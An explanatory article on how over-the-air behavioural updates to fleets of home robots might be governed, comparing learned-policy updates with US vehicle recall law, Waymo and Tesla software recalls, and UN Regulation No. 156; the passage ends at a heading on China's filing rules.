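# Governing behavioural updates to fleets of home robots

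## What a behavioural update to a home robot changes

A home robot does physical chores in a private household, such as folding laundry or clearing a table. The current generation runs on learned policies, which are neural networks trained to turn what a robot senses and is told into movements. The maker trains the network centrally and puts the same copy on every robot in service. Together these robots form the maker's fleet. The maker sends newer versions to the fleet over the internet, in what are called over-the-air updates. An over-the-air update is a behavioural update if it changes what a robot does in some situation. It usually does this by changing the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

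Makers send updates so that their robots can do more or work faster. An update may also make a robot worse at something, which engineers call a regression, and in a home a regression can mean broken glass or a hurt child. Carmakers already send software updates to heavy machines under recall law and approval rules, so those rules are the obvious precedent to consider. How well they fit home robots depends on what an update changes inside the robot.

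### Home robots at the end of 2026

Few households have such a robot yet. The most detailed results come from Sunday, an American start-up whose robot Memo folds laundry. In autumn 2026, Sunday put Memo into 20 homes that were new to it. According to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 4 December 2026), the robots did 121 folding jobs over several weeks, handled 1,860 garments and worked without a remote operator 99.8% of the time. These figures are Sunday's own and cover a single chore. The company had earlier planned to select 50 households for late 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

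Weave Robotics sells Isaac 0, a laundry-folding machine, for roughly $8,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) describes weekly AI updates and remote specialists who step in when the machine gets stuck. Isaac 1, the mobile successor, costs $449 a month, and TechRadar's *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry* gave September as the expected start of deliveries, in California only. Isaac 1 also makes beds and puts away toys. Weave built it to work mostly alone, with remote help for harder tasks, and according to the market guide Humanoid.Guide, it gains abilities through software updates.

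The company 1X takes pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X promised the first home deliveries for 2026, but on 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". Owners can book a 1X employee to control NEO remotely for a chore it does not know, and 1X told The Robot Report that the robot would gain abilities with every software update. The remote sessions contribute to those gains, because the first robots are partly remote-controlled and their work in real homes also trains the AI, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

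Chores with more variety than laundry remain hard. Figure, another American maker, tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% with a model that Figure had trained without its data on human behaviour. The gap gives some idea of how much a robot's performance can change with its weights.

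### The policy and the software around it

Many makers build the policy as a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model treats control as a form of text prediction, continuing a sequence of image and language units with the next piece of movement. Some designs use a separate module, called an action expert, for the last step. It starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a short stretch of motion. The robot carries out that stretch, takes new camera images and computes the next stretch.

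Makers often split control of a robot between a slow network and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, System 2 interprets the scene and the goal, while System 1 turns the result into joint movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with a third layer, System 0, which Figure trained entirely in simulation. System 1 now uses the body's position and input from head and palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors to control every joint from the legs to the fingers.

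A robot that clears tables needs other software besides its policy. A planner breaks the job into steps, a memory stores the dishwasher's location, and motor control turns target positions into electric current. The robot should also have fixed safety limits, written in ordinary code, that cap speed and force or keep it out of certain rooms regardless of the policy's output. NEO, for example, is meant to have "no go" zones in the home. Such limits work only on quantities the robot can measure. A force cap limits how hard an arm can push, but it doesn't account for whether the cup in the gripper holds hot tea.

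The borders between these parts vary by maker and are shifting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) treats whole-body motor control, like object handling, as a task for large trained models. An update to a model's weights can therefore also change a robot's balance and gait, which hand-written code used to control.

### How a fleet retrains its policy

Robots in service record what their cameras saw, what their arms did and whether the task succeeded. A central computer, the learner, retrains the shared policy on the pooled records and sends new weights back to the robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other twelve were split evenly among four tasks that take three to five minutes each: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit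 juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes into a box.

Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings. About 337 hours were successful human demonstrations, 128 were attempts by older policies, and in the remaining 188 people deliberately explored ways to fail. The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations. Then a second network, the critic, learned to estimate how well an attempt would turn out from the scene and a proposed movement. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended in success and 0 otherwise. Training then pulled the policy towards this target:

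π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here, s is the robot's sensor input and instruction, a is about one second of movement, π₀ is the policy that imitates the demonstrations, Q is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much weight the estimate gets. Movements with a high estimate become more likely, but the factor π₀ keeps the policy close to what people demonstrated.

In the next stage the robots worked for four hours, for a total of roughly 60 robot-hours. Human operators took over when they saw the need, and their corrections became part of the data. The learner sent out new weights every 50 training steps. In a run that Wang and colleagues timed, the median delay before a robot had loaded a new version was 38 seconds. Only the action expert changed during this stage, while the part of the network that handles images and language stayed frozen.

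Training on the recordings raised the average score from 0.76, with imitation alone, to 0.88, and the hours of fleet experience raised it to 0.95. On the four long tasks, the whole procedure raised the score from 0.68 to 0.91 and shortened the average attempt by about 24 seconds. Evaluators marked each sub-step of these long tasks and gave half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, so 0.91 does not mean that 91% of attempts went well from start to finish.

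The reward also affects how the updated robot behaves. It does not penalise knocking into a bystander if the task still succeeds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety. It does favour speed, because they discount later success by a factor of 0.9999 per control step. At 30 steps a second, a success after three minutes is worth 0.58 at the start of the attempt, and a success after five minutes is worth 0.41.

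The published algorithm broadcasts newly trained versions without a promotion gate, a test that a candidate version must pass before it replaces the one in service. That is defensible for an experiment with 16 robots and operators ready to take over. In private homes, the same loop would expose people who have no part in the experiment to untested behaviour.

### Four kinds of change

The word "update" covers several kinds of change that need different checks. New weights replace the robot's policy, so any of its movements may differ, even though it looks the same and takes the same commands.

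A new prompt or planner changes the instructions that reach the policy, but not the policy itself. A maker might replace "clear the table" with "clear the table, glasses first". A reviewer can read both versions and see what changed, but cannot be sure from the wording what the robot will do, because a network still turns the words into actions. *Learning while Deploying* used a short phrase such as "Make Tea" as the entire instruction for a job of several minutes, and the robot relied on the network's weights for the rest.

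Operating limits are the places, tasks and conditions in which a system is allowed to act. Suppose a maker allows robots that have so far worked only in living rooms to work in kitchens too. The robots will now encounter hot pans, which earlier tests may not have included, even though the model's weights are unchanged and the new rule may be a single clear line.

An individual robot can learn after delivery, without any release by the maker. In the mild form, it stores a fact, such as that the household keeps its cups on the lower shelf, and anyone with access to the memory can read or delete it. In the stronger form, the robot adjusts its own weights. A fleet then ends up with thousands of slightly different policies, none exactly the one the maker tested. Perlo and colleagues count continuous learning among the features that challenge existing safety testing. Neither of the two cases above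 involved learning of this kind. The 16 robots shared one policy throughout, and Memo entered its 20 homes without extra training for them.

One release can combine several of these changes. For example, it may include both a faster policy and a higher speed cap, and a reviewer who reads only the cap would miss the policy, which is the larger change.

### Why new weights are the hardest to inspect

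An engineer can list the lines that changed in conventional software and trace what each one affects, but cannot do this with a model's weights. The action expert in *Learning while Deploying* has about 300 million weights, and comparing two versions shows only that the numbers differ, not which movements differ or in which rooms. The effect is also not confined to the task the maker wanted to improve, since the same weights serve every task and training on one can make the robot worse at another.

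Makers therefore find out what a new policy does by running it, and each run covers one of the many situations that arise in real homes. An average over these runs can hide a decline on one task. Wang and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger, an older method that learns from human corrections. It raised the average score over the eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85, but its score on the tea task fell from 0.64 to 0.60. That drop is small and may be due to chance.

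Robots that share weights also share faults. A policy that misjudges the edge of a glass table will do so in every home with a glass table from the day the update arrives, unlike a worn motor, which affects only one robot. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that improvements to reusable robot models could spread through software faster than institutions adjust, and that the provider has control while the effects on safety appear where the machines operate. Liu writes mainly about labour markets and describes this as a possibility, not an established outcome. The 38-second delivery shows that the technical means already exist for a home fleet. Shared weights also make faults easier to find and fix, because a fault on one robot is evidence about all the others and a repair can reach the fleet as fast as the fault did.

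### A maker with 10,000 robots

Suppose a maker has 10,000 home robots, each active for four hours a day, for a total of 40,000 robot-hours daily. No home fleet that large is known to be operating. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that the number of humanoids actually working anywhere is in the low thousands. But 10,000 is 1X's first-year production target, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, so a fleet of that size is plausible.

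The maker has trained a policy that clears tables faster and wants to send it to the fleet. The update changes only the weights, leaving the planner, prompts, operating limits and hardware as they are. In the maker's own trials, the robots finish sooner and drop no more plates than before.

An update that makes a robot clear tables faster has to change how the robot does the job. The arm may pause less before it grips or swing more quickly past someone still sitting at the table, or the robot may now carry two glasses at once. Some of these changes are harmless, and some matter only in a home with a toddler or a long tablecloth, which the test kitchen may not have had. "Clears tables faster" would be an accurate description of the update, but nobody could tell from the file which of these changes it included.

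## How the US vehicle regulator treats software fixes as recalls

If the faster policy injured someone at a dinner table, its maker could correct the weights and send them to all 10,000 robots. A carmaker can also update its cars remotely, but in the United States it has to do more than send the correction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, treats the repair of a dangerous fault as a recall, whether a mechanic fits a new part or the car downloads new software without going to a garage. In a recall, the maker must declare a safety defect, notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the defect free of charge.

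Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles or their software before sale. Recall law deals with dangers that appear later.

### What counts as a defect

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when an accident happens. The defect may be in a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and performance matters most for learned software. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. Misuse by owners does not excuse the maker if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it.

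Under the 1975 test, NHTSA can rely on what the vehicles did to prove a defect. It could rarely prove one if it had to identify the faulty weights in a neural network. In 2016 guidance, NHTSA took the position that the Act covers software, including software that a maker installs after the sale.

The maker normally decides whether a defect exists. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a Field Safety Committee handles urgent problems and a Safety Board decides on recalls. NHTSA can investigate on its own initiative or after a petition from the public, and it can order a recall, but makers nearly always file one first. Companies therefore like to call their recalls voluntary, as Waymo did in a statement to NPR, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. But their choice is limited, because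 a maker that has determined that a safety defect exists must report it, and a federal court ruled in 1983 that this duty also applies to a maker that should have determined that one exists.

### From defect report to recall query

After deciding on a recall, the maker has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report. Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets this deadline and lists what the report should cover: the vehicles concerned, the defect and its risk, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April 2026 to recall its software because vehicles might drive onto flooded roads, and the company reported on 1 May, the fifth working day. It filed without a final remedy, as makers do when they don't yet have one. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive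 onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

The maker must notify owners of the defect by post within 60 days of the report. It submits a draft of the letter to NHTSA at least five days before mailing it. If there is no remedy yet, the maker sends owners an interim letter about the danger, then a second letter once the remedy is ready. A vehicle leasing company must forward the letter to the vehicle's driver within ten days.

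The maker then repairs the vehicle, replaces it or refunds the price, less depreciation. It cannot charge for this if the vehicle is up to 15 years old. It also sends NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, so the agency can follow a recall for about five years.

If a remedy fails, NHTSA opens an investigation called a recall query. The agency can demand data from the maker and, after a hearing, order it to do more. These queries also cover ordinary software. Ford had recalled some Maverick pickup trucks because the rear-view camera image could freeze while the truck was reversing, and dealers updated the radio software that displays it. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query after five owners of repaired trucks complained that the image still froze.

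### The argument over the word "recall"

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has been the most vocal critic of calling software fixes "recalls". In February 2023, after Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over its driver assistance software, he called the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. To most people, a recall means a trip to a workshop. Recall statistics can also make a company that repairs its whole fleet overnight look worse than one that repairs slowly or finds fewer of its own faults. Owners who keep receiving letters about updates already installed in their cars may stop reading the letters.

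While NHTSA was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect the lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. In an October 2021 letter, NHTSA told Tesla that a manufacturer that uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a safety defect must also file a recall report. Under the law, the defect triggers this duty, however the manufacturer delivers the fix.

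Musk has a point about the word "recall", and Congress could replace it, but the duties that come with a recall are harder to give up. In a petition to NHTSA in June 2026, a member of the public alleged that Ford knew why certain truck and van engines were wearing out, released a software patch that raised their idle speed, and told owners nothing. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate, and the allegation may be wrong. But if a manufacturer fixes a dangerous fault without telling owners or the regulator, owners cannot know what risk they faced, and the regulator has no declared remedy to check if the fault returns.

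### Defects in software that worked as designed

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a feature it had deliberately built. The test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software let cars roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. After two meetings with NHTSA, it agreed to disable the feature through an over-the-air update. The behaviour was unacceptable in software that would repeat it in every car, even though human drivers often roll through stop signs.

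In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in 950 vehicles after a crash that seriously injured a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October, another car had hit her and thrown her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software misread the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle pulled over out of traffic, as it usually did after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. The recall changed the software so that vehicles would stay where they were after a crash of this kind. Pulling over is often safe, but the software did it at the wrong time. A home robot could make a similar mistake if it backed away after bumping into a child whose sleeve was caught in its gripper.

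Tesla's largest recall of this sort involved Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs the driver to pay attention. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation of crashes, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

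NHTSA opened a recall query the following April because cars with the new software had crashed and its first tests of the remedy had raised concerns. The agency said owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent later updates that seemed to address the same problem without making them part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The query was still open in 2025.

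### Waymo's school bus update

Waymo owns all the driverless taxis it runs. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls by the company as of June 2026. The early ones addressed low-speed collisions with gates, chains, utility poles and towed vehicles. The later ones are more instructive because Waymo tried several kinds of remedy, and problems continued after some of them.

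| Problem | Vehicles | First response | Report to NHTSA | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software fix from 5 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | In all vehicles by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Tighter operating limits on 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | In development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving in April and May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | In all vehicles by 29 June 2026 |
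| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Software update on 6 November 2026, then no freeway driving | 19 November 2026 | In development in November 2026 |

The school bus fault came from a software update, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release of August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing, because the software determined that the car was in the bus's way. The update did not change the priority-vehicle feature itself, so an engineer who reviewed only that feature would have found nothing new.

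Waymo's monitoring detected the earliest known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, 15 days after the last car received the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault but no collisions.

A television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents. The day after the Safety Board's decision, NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. At least five happened after Waymo told the district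 it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's vehicles because most of the incidents it had found took place after 17 November 2025, when every car had the remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had begun its own inquiry in January, as School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reported.

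The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so there was much more time for incidents afterwards. Some of them may also have had another cause, which is why NHTSA has asked about causes. Judging the remedy properly would require comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix. Waymo is best placed to count those encounters.

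### Tightening the limits before correcting the software

In both recalls of spring 2026, Waymo first restricted where its cars could drive. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction made cars less likely to encounter such water, but a car that did might still have driven into it. NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim remedy, and its reply of 11 May made clear that it still expected a final one.

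On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, eight weeks after the first incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

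On 17 June, NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still described the remedy as under development. In its report of the same date, as published by NHTSA, Waymo promised software improvements in a single sentence. But the company had started updating its cars the day before. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow the cars when they might be in one. Waymo began to return to the freeways on 25 June and filed the full description of the remedy on 2 July.

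Waymo may well have briefed NHTSA in private, since it told Motor1 that it had notified state and federal regulators of the problem before deciding on the recall (*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*). But it did not need NHTSA's permission to return the cars to freeways. By 30 July they were driving on them again in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to WTKS's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

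The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, so the last three happened after yet another fix, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The dates are not entirely certain, because a California official placed an incident with three cars on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and this may be the same event as the three incidents dated 9 November. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents.

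Before the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will have to prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the state's freeways. California can require this proof because it controls the permit. NHTSA did not require it in June, when Waymo itself decided that its cars were ready.

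Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes on 19 November without a final remedy. On the same day it filed another, for cars that misunderstood police officers directing traffic. Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In June, the engineer and safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that in the school bus, flood and construction zone cases, Waymo applied a quick fix, kept driving, had further incidents and only then issued a recall. The construction zone and school bus cases fit this pattern well. By the time Waymo filed its school bus recall, the Austin school district had listed at least five violations after the announced fix. The flood case fits least well, because Waymo's report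 on it lists a single incident and a decision to recall four days later. Koopman also concludes that narrow restrictions are hard to make work, because unmapped hazards keep appearing. The events in May support this. Waymo had tried in April to steer its cars around known closures, but a month later seven of them drove into a closure in another city. Waymo ruled out further freeway incidents only by taking its cars off the freeway altogether.

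### What carries over to home robots

A home robot is not a motor vehicle, so none of this law applies to it. In the United States it is a consumer product, with a different regulator and different reporting rules. The vehicle cases are still a useful model, and parts of it would work in a home with little change.

The definition of a defect is one such part. If a new policy makes robots drop hot pans, the record of dropped pans should be enough to establish a defect, even if nobody can find the cause in the policy's weights. It should not matter that the maker can send a corrected policy the same evening, or that the robots behaved as their designers intended. A maker should also be able to identify the affected robots by software version, as Waymo did when it recalled every version released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. This is simple while all robots share one policy. If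 each robot adjusts its own weights at home, a version number no longer identifies what the robot will do, and the maker may have to recall all of them.

The Waymo cases fit home robots worst on ownership. Waymo told NHTSA in its reports that there were no owners to notify of the defect, because the company owns every car. It could also update or ground the whole fleet without asking anyone. Households may switch a robot off for weeks, keep it offline or decline an update, so a maker could not count on reaching all 10,000 robots in 12 days. Tesla's Autopilot recall is the closer precedent, because Tesla owners could decline or undo part of the remedy.

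Households can rent 1X's NEO by the month instead of buying it, in which case the company might remain the owner. If 1X then followed Waymo's reasoning, the family living with the robot would receive no notice. Vehicle law requires leasing companies to forward recall letters to their customers, but only for leases of at least four months, so a monthly subscription might not qualify. For home robots, the duty to notify should depend on who lives with the robot.

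Faults in homes are also harder for outsiders to see. The school bus case grew because a television station had a video and a school district kept a list. When a robot swings its arm too close to a toddler, only one family sees it, and they may think it was a single odd movement because they can't know that 30 other families saw the same thing that week. In the fleet of 10,000 robots, working 40,000 robot-hours a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours would appear every two and a half days, each time in a different home. Only the maker could connect the cases, and it would have to collect reports of them to do so.

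Tightening the operating limits first is probably the most useful practice to copy, because it takes effect at once and does not require a new policy. But the limit must not rely on the ability that has just failed. After a robot has hit a child it did not notice, a rule against clearing tables when children are present offers little protection, because the robot would have to notice the child to obey it. Waymo could use road maps and weather data to keep its cars away from some hazards, but home robot makers have no comparable map of which homes have glass tables unless they record what is inside them. They would therefore often have to switch off a whole task, as Waymo did with freeways. Table clearing would stop in every home until the new policy was ready, including the thousands where it had caused no trouble. Robotaxi passengers can still reach most places by slower roads, but a household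 that bought the robot to clear tables would lose what it paid for. The maker would be under pressure to restore the task early.

The remedy would be another behavioural update. The change that caused the school bus fault was meant to improve the cars' predictions, and a corrected table-clearing policy could also introduce a new fault. US recall law requires the maker to provide a remedy, and NHTSA can question that remedy once incidents accumulate, but the maker alone decides whether the new software is good enough to send.

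## What vehicle rules require of a software update system

US recall law applies once a danger has appeared. The European Union, Japan and many other countries also require type approval, in which an authority must certify that a vehicle model meets the rules before the maker can sell it. An approval describes the model as tested, but an over-the-air update can later change every car of that model. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 22 January 2021, governs how makers handle such changes.

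UN Regulation No. 156 comes from a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply the forum's regulations recognise each other's approvals. The EU made No. 156 a requirement for vehicle approval through an act published on EUR-Lex. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish version in the EU's Official Journal, defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. The weights of a learned policy are digital data, so a similar rule for robots could cover them without a new definition.

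### The company certificate

The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. To get one, the maker describes these processes and signs a declaration that it will maintain them. An approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, assesses the processes. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check at any time whether the maker still complies, and withdraw the certificate if it does not.

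A maker needs a certificate to apply for approval of a new vehicle type under the regulation. If the certificate expires, the approvals the maker already holds stay valid, so no car has to come off the road.

The authority then tests a vehicle of the type in question to verify that the maker has implemented its documented measures. After that, the maker decides which updates to notify the authority about, and many are released without the authority seeing them first. The authority must periodically review the maker's processes and decisions, especially decisions not to notify it of an update, and it can do so by sampling.

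Regulators have not settled which authority should do the checking. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the company and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In March 2026 it proposed that the same authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's working papers. Associations of vehicle and parts makers objected in September that companies would then need two or three approvals of the same management system, according to a later GlobalAutoRegs summary. A robot maker that sells in many countries would likewise want to deal with one auditor, while a national authority would want to see the evidence itself.

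### Versions, dependencies and target vehicles

The maker must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system, from the first one onwards, along with the hardware it runs on. The record of each version includes integrity validation data, such as a checksum, which is a short value calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum will almost certainly change.

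Before an update, the maker has to work out which other systems depend on the one it is changing. For a robot, this can matter even if the other systems don't change. Suppose the arm's usual speed near the table rises from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, still below a cap of 1 metre per second. If the software that detects people needs 0.2 seconds to react, the arm now travels 16 centimetres before it starts to brake, instead of 10. The detector and the cap together now provide a smaller safety margin, even though neither has changed.

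The maker must also identify the target vehicles and confirm, before release, that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. A car that has missed several updates may be running an old version of something the new software relies on. Home robots would need the same check, because some will have been switched off for months. But the check covers only the robot's hardware and software, so a robot with the right gripper and planner would pass whether it works for a single adult or in a home with a toddler and a glass table.

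### The number called RXSWIN

An RXSWIN identifies the software that matters to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. The X stands for the number of that regulation, and SWIN for "software identification number". Steering falls under UN Regulation No. 79. According to the certification company UL, its RXSWIN therefore starts with "RX79", followed by the maker's own number for a version of the steering software.

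In an invented example, the number RX79-0412 stands in the maker's register for version 3.1 of the steering controller and version 1.8 of the motor controller, each with its checksum. The maker then corrects a misspelled diagnostic message, which turns version 3.1 into 3.2. This does not affect the approval, so the number can stay the same, and the maker only adds the new version and checksum to the register. Later, the maker changes how strongly the motor helps the driver at low speed. If this requires the authority to extend the approval, the number must also change, for example to RX79-0413. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port and look up which software should be installed.

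UL advises makers to use a unique number for each software version. UNECE's text requires a new RXSWIN (the software identification number) only if a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same RXSWIN while running different software, provided the difference does not affect the approval. The maker has to track the versions in between in its register.

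### Whether an update affects what the authority approved

The central step is a decision by the maker, which it must record. Three clauses of the regulation describe it:

- Under 7.1.1.8, the maker assesses whether the update will affect an approved system, including any parameter that defines the system or that the authority used to approve it.
- Under 7.1.1.9, it assesses whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or disabled at approval, or changes other functions or parameters laid down in law. It has to consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether changed functions affect the approval.
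- Under 7.1.1.10, it assesses whether the update affects any other system needed for safe and continued operation, or changes the vehicle's functions compared with those it had at registration.

These questions work well for conventional software, whose changes an engineer can trace. For a learned policy, the question about test results is the hardest to answer, because the authority's results came from the old weights. On a strict reading, the clause invalidates all earlier behavioural test results whenever the weights change.

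The maker stores a record of each update, containing the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update, the list of target vehicles with confirmation that they are compatible, and a description in nine fields, from the update's purpose to confirmation that it has passed verification and validation. Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job in actual use.

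### Extra duties for over-the-air updates

A remote update can fail halfway with no mechanic present to notice. Clause 7.2.2 therefore requires the maker to ensure that, if an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning a mode without unreasonable risk. The vehicle may start installing only if it has enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, restore the previous version. If installing an update during a journey might be unsafe, the maker must show how it will prevent the vehicle from being driven during installation. If the update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, a competent person must be present or in control.

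Before installation, the maker must also be able to tell the vehicle's user the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long the update should take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards it tells the user whether the update succeeded and what changed.

Most of this would work for a home robot with small adjustments. A robot should install new weights while it is on its charger, with its gripper empty and its arms at rest. A humanoid needs particular care, because a standing robot that loses its balance controller during an update will fall over.

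### What ISO 24089 and the changes of 2026 add

Regulation No. 156 lists the processes a maker must have but gives little detail on how to run them. ISO 24089, an international standard published in 2023, covers more of the engineering. It sets requirements for the company, each project, the servers that send updates, the vehicles that receive them, and the update package. It also covers the campaign, in which the maker selects vehicles, delivers the package and follows up on the results. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, calls ISO 24089 the closest applicable standard to No. 156. A robot maker could adopt much of it voluntarily. This would help the maker deliver the right package to the right robots, but the standard does not specify how safely a robot should perform a task such as clearing a table.

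The 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Under the original text, a maker could omit the software identification number (RXSWIN) if it declared its software versions to the authority instead. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the new series as making the number mandatory for updates after registration. According to a working paper described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, every approval that the maker assesses during an update needs its own number, unless the maker plans no updates for the system concerned. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), would add software identification numbers to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking and steering.

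A revised interpretation document went to the forum for its June 2026 session. This non-binding guidance explains how a maker can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. It covers the 01 series and refers to ISO 24089 for support. All of these changes make it easier to establish what software a vehicle runs, but none sets a standard for how the software should behave.

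### China's filing rules

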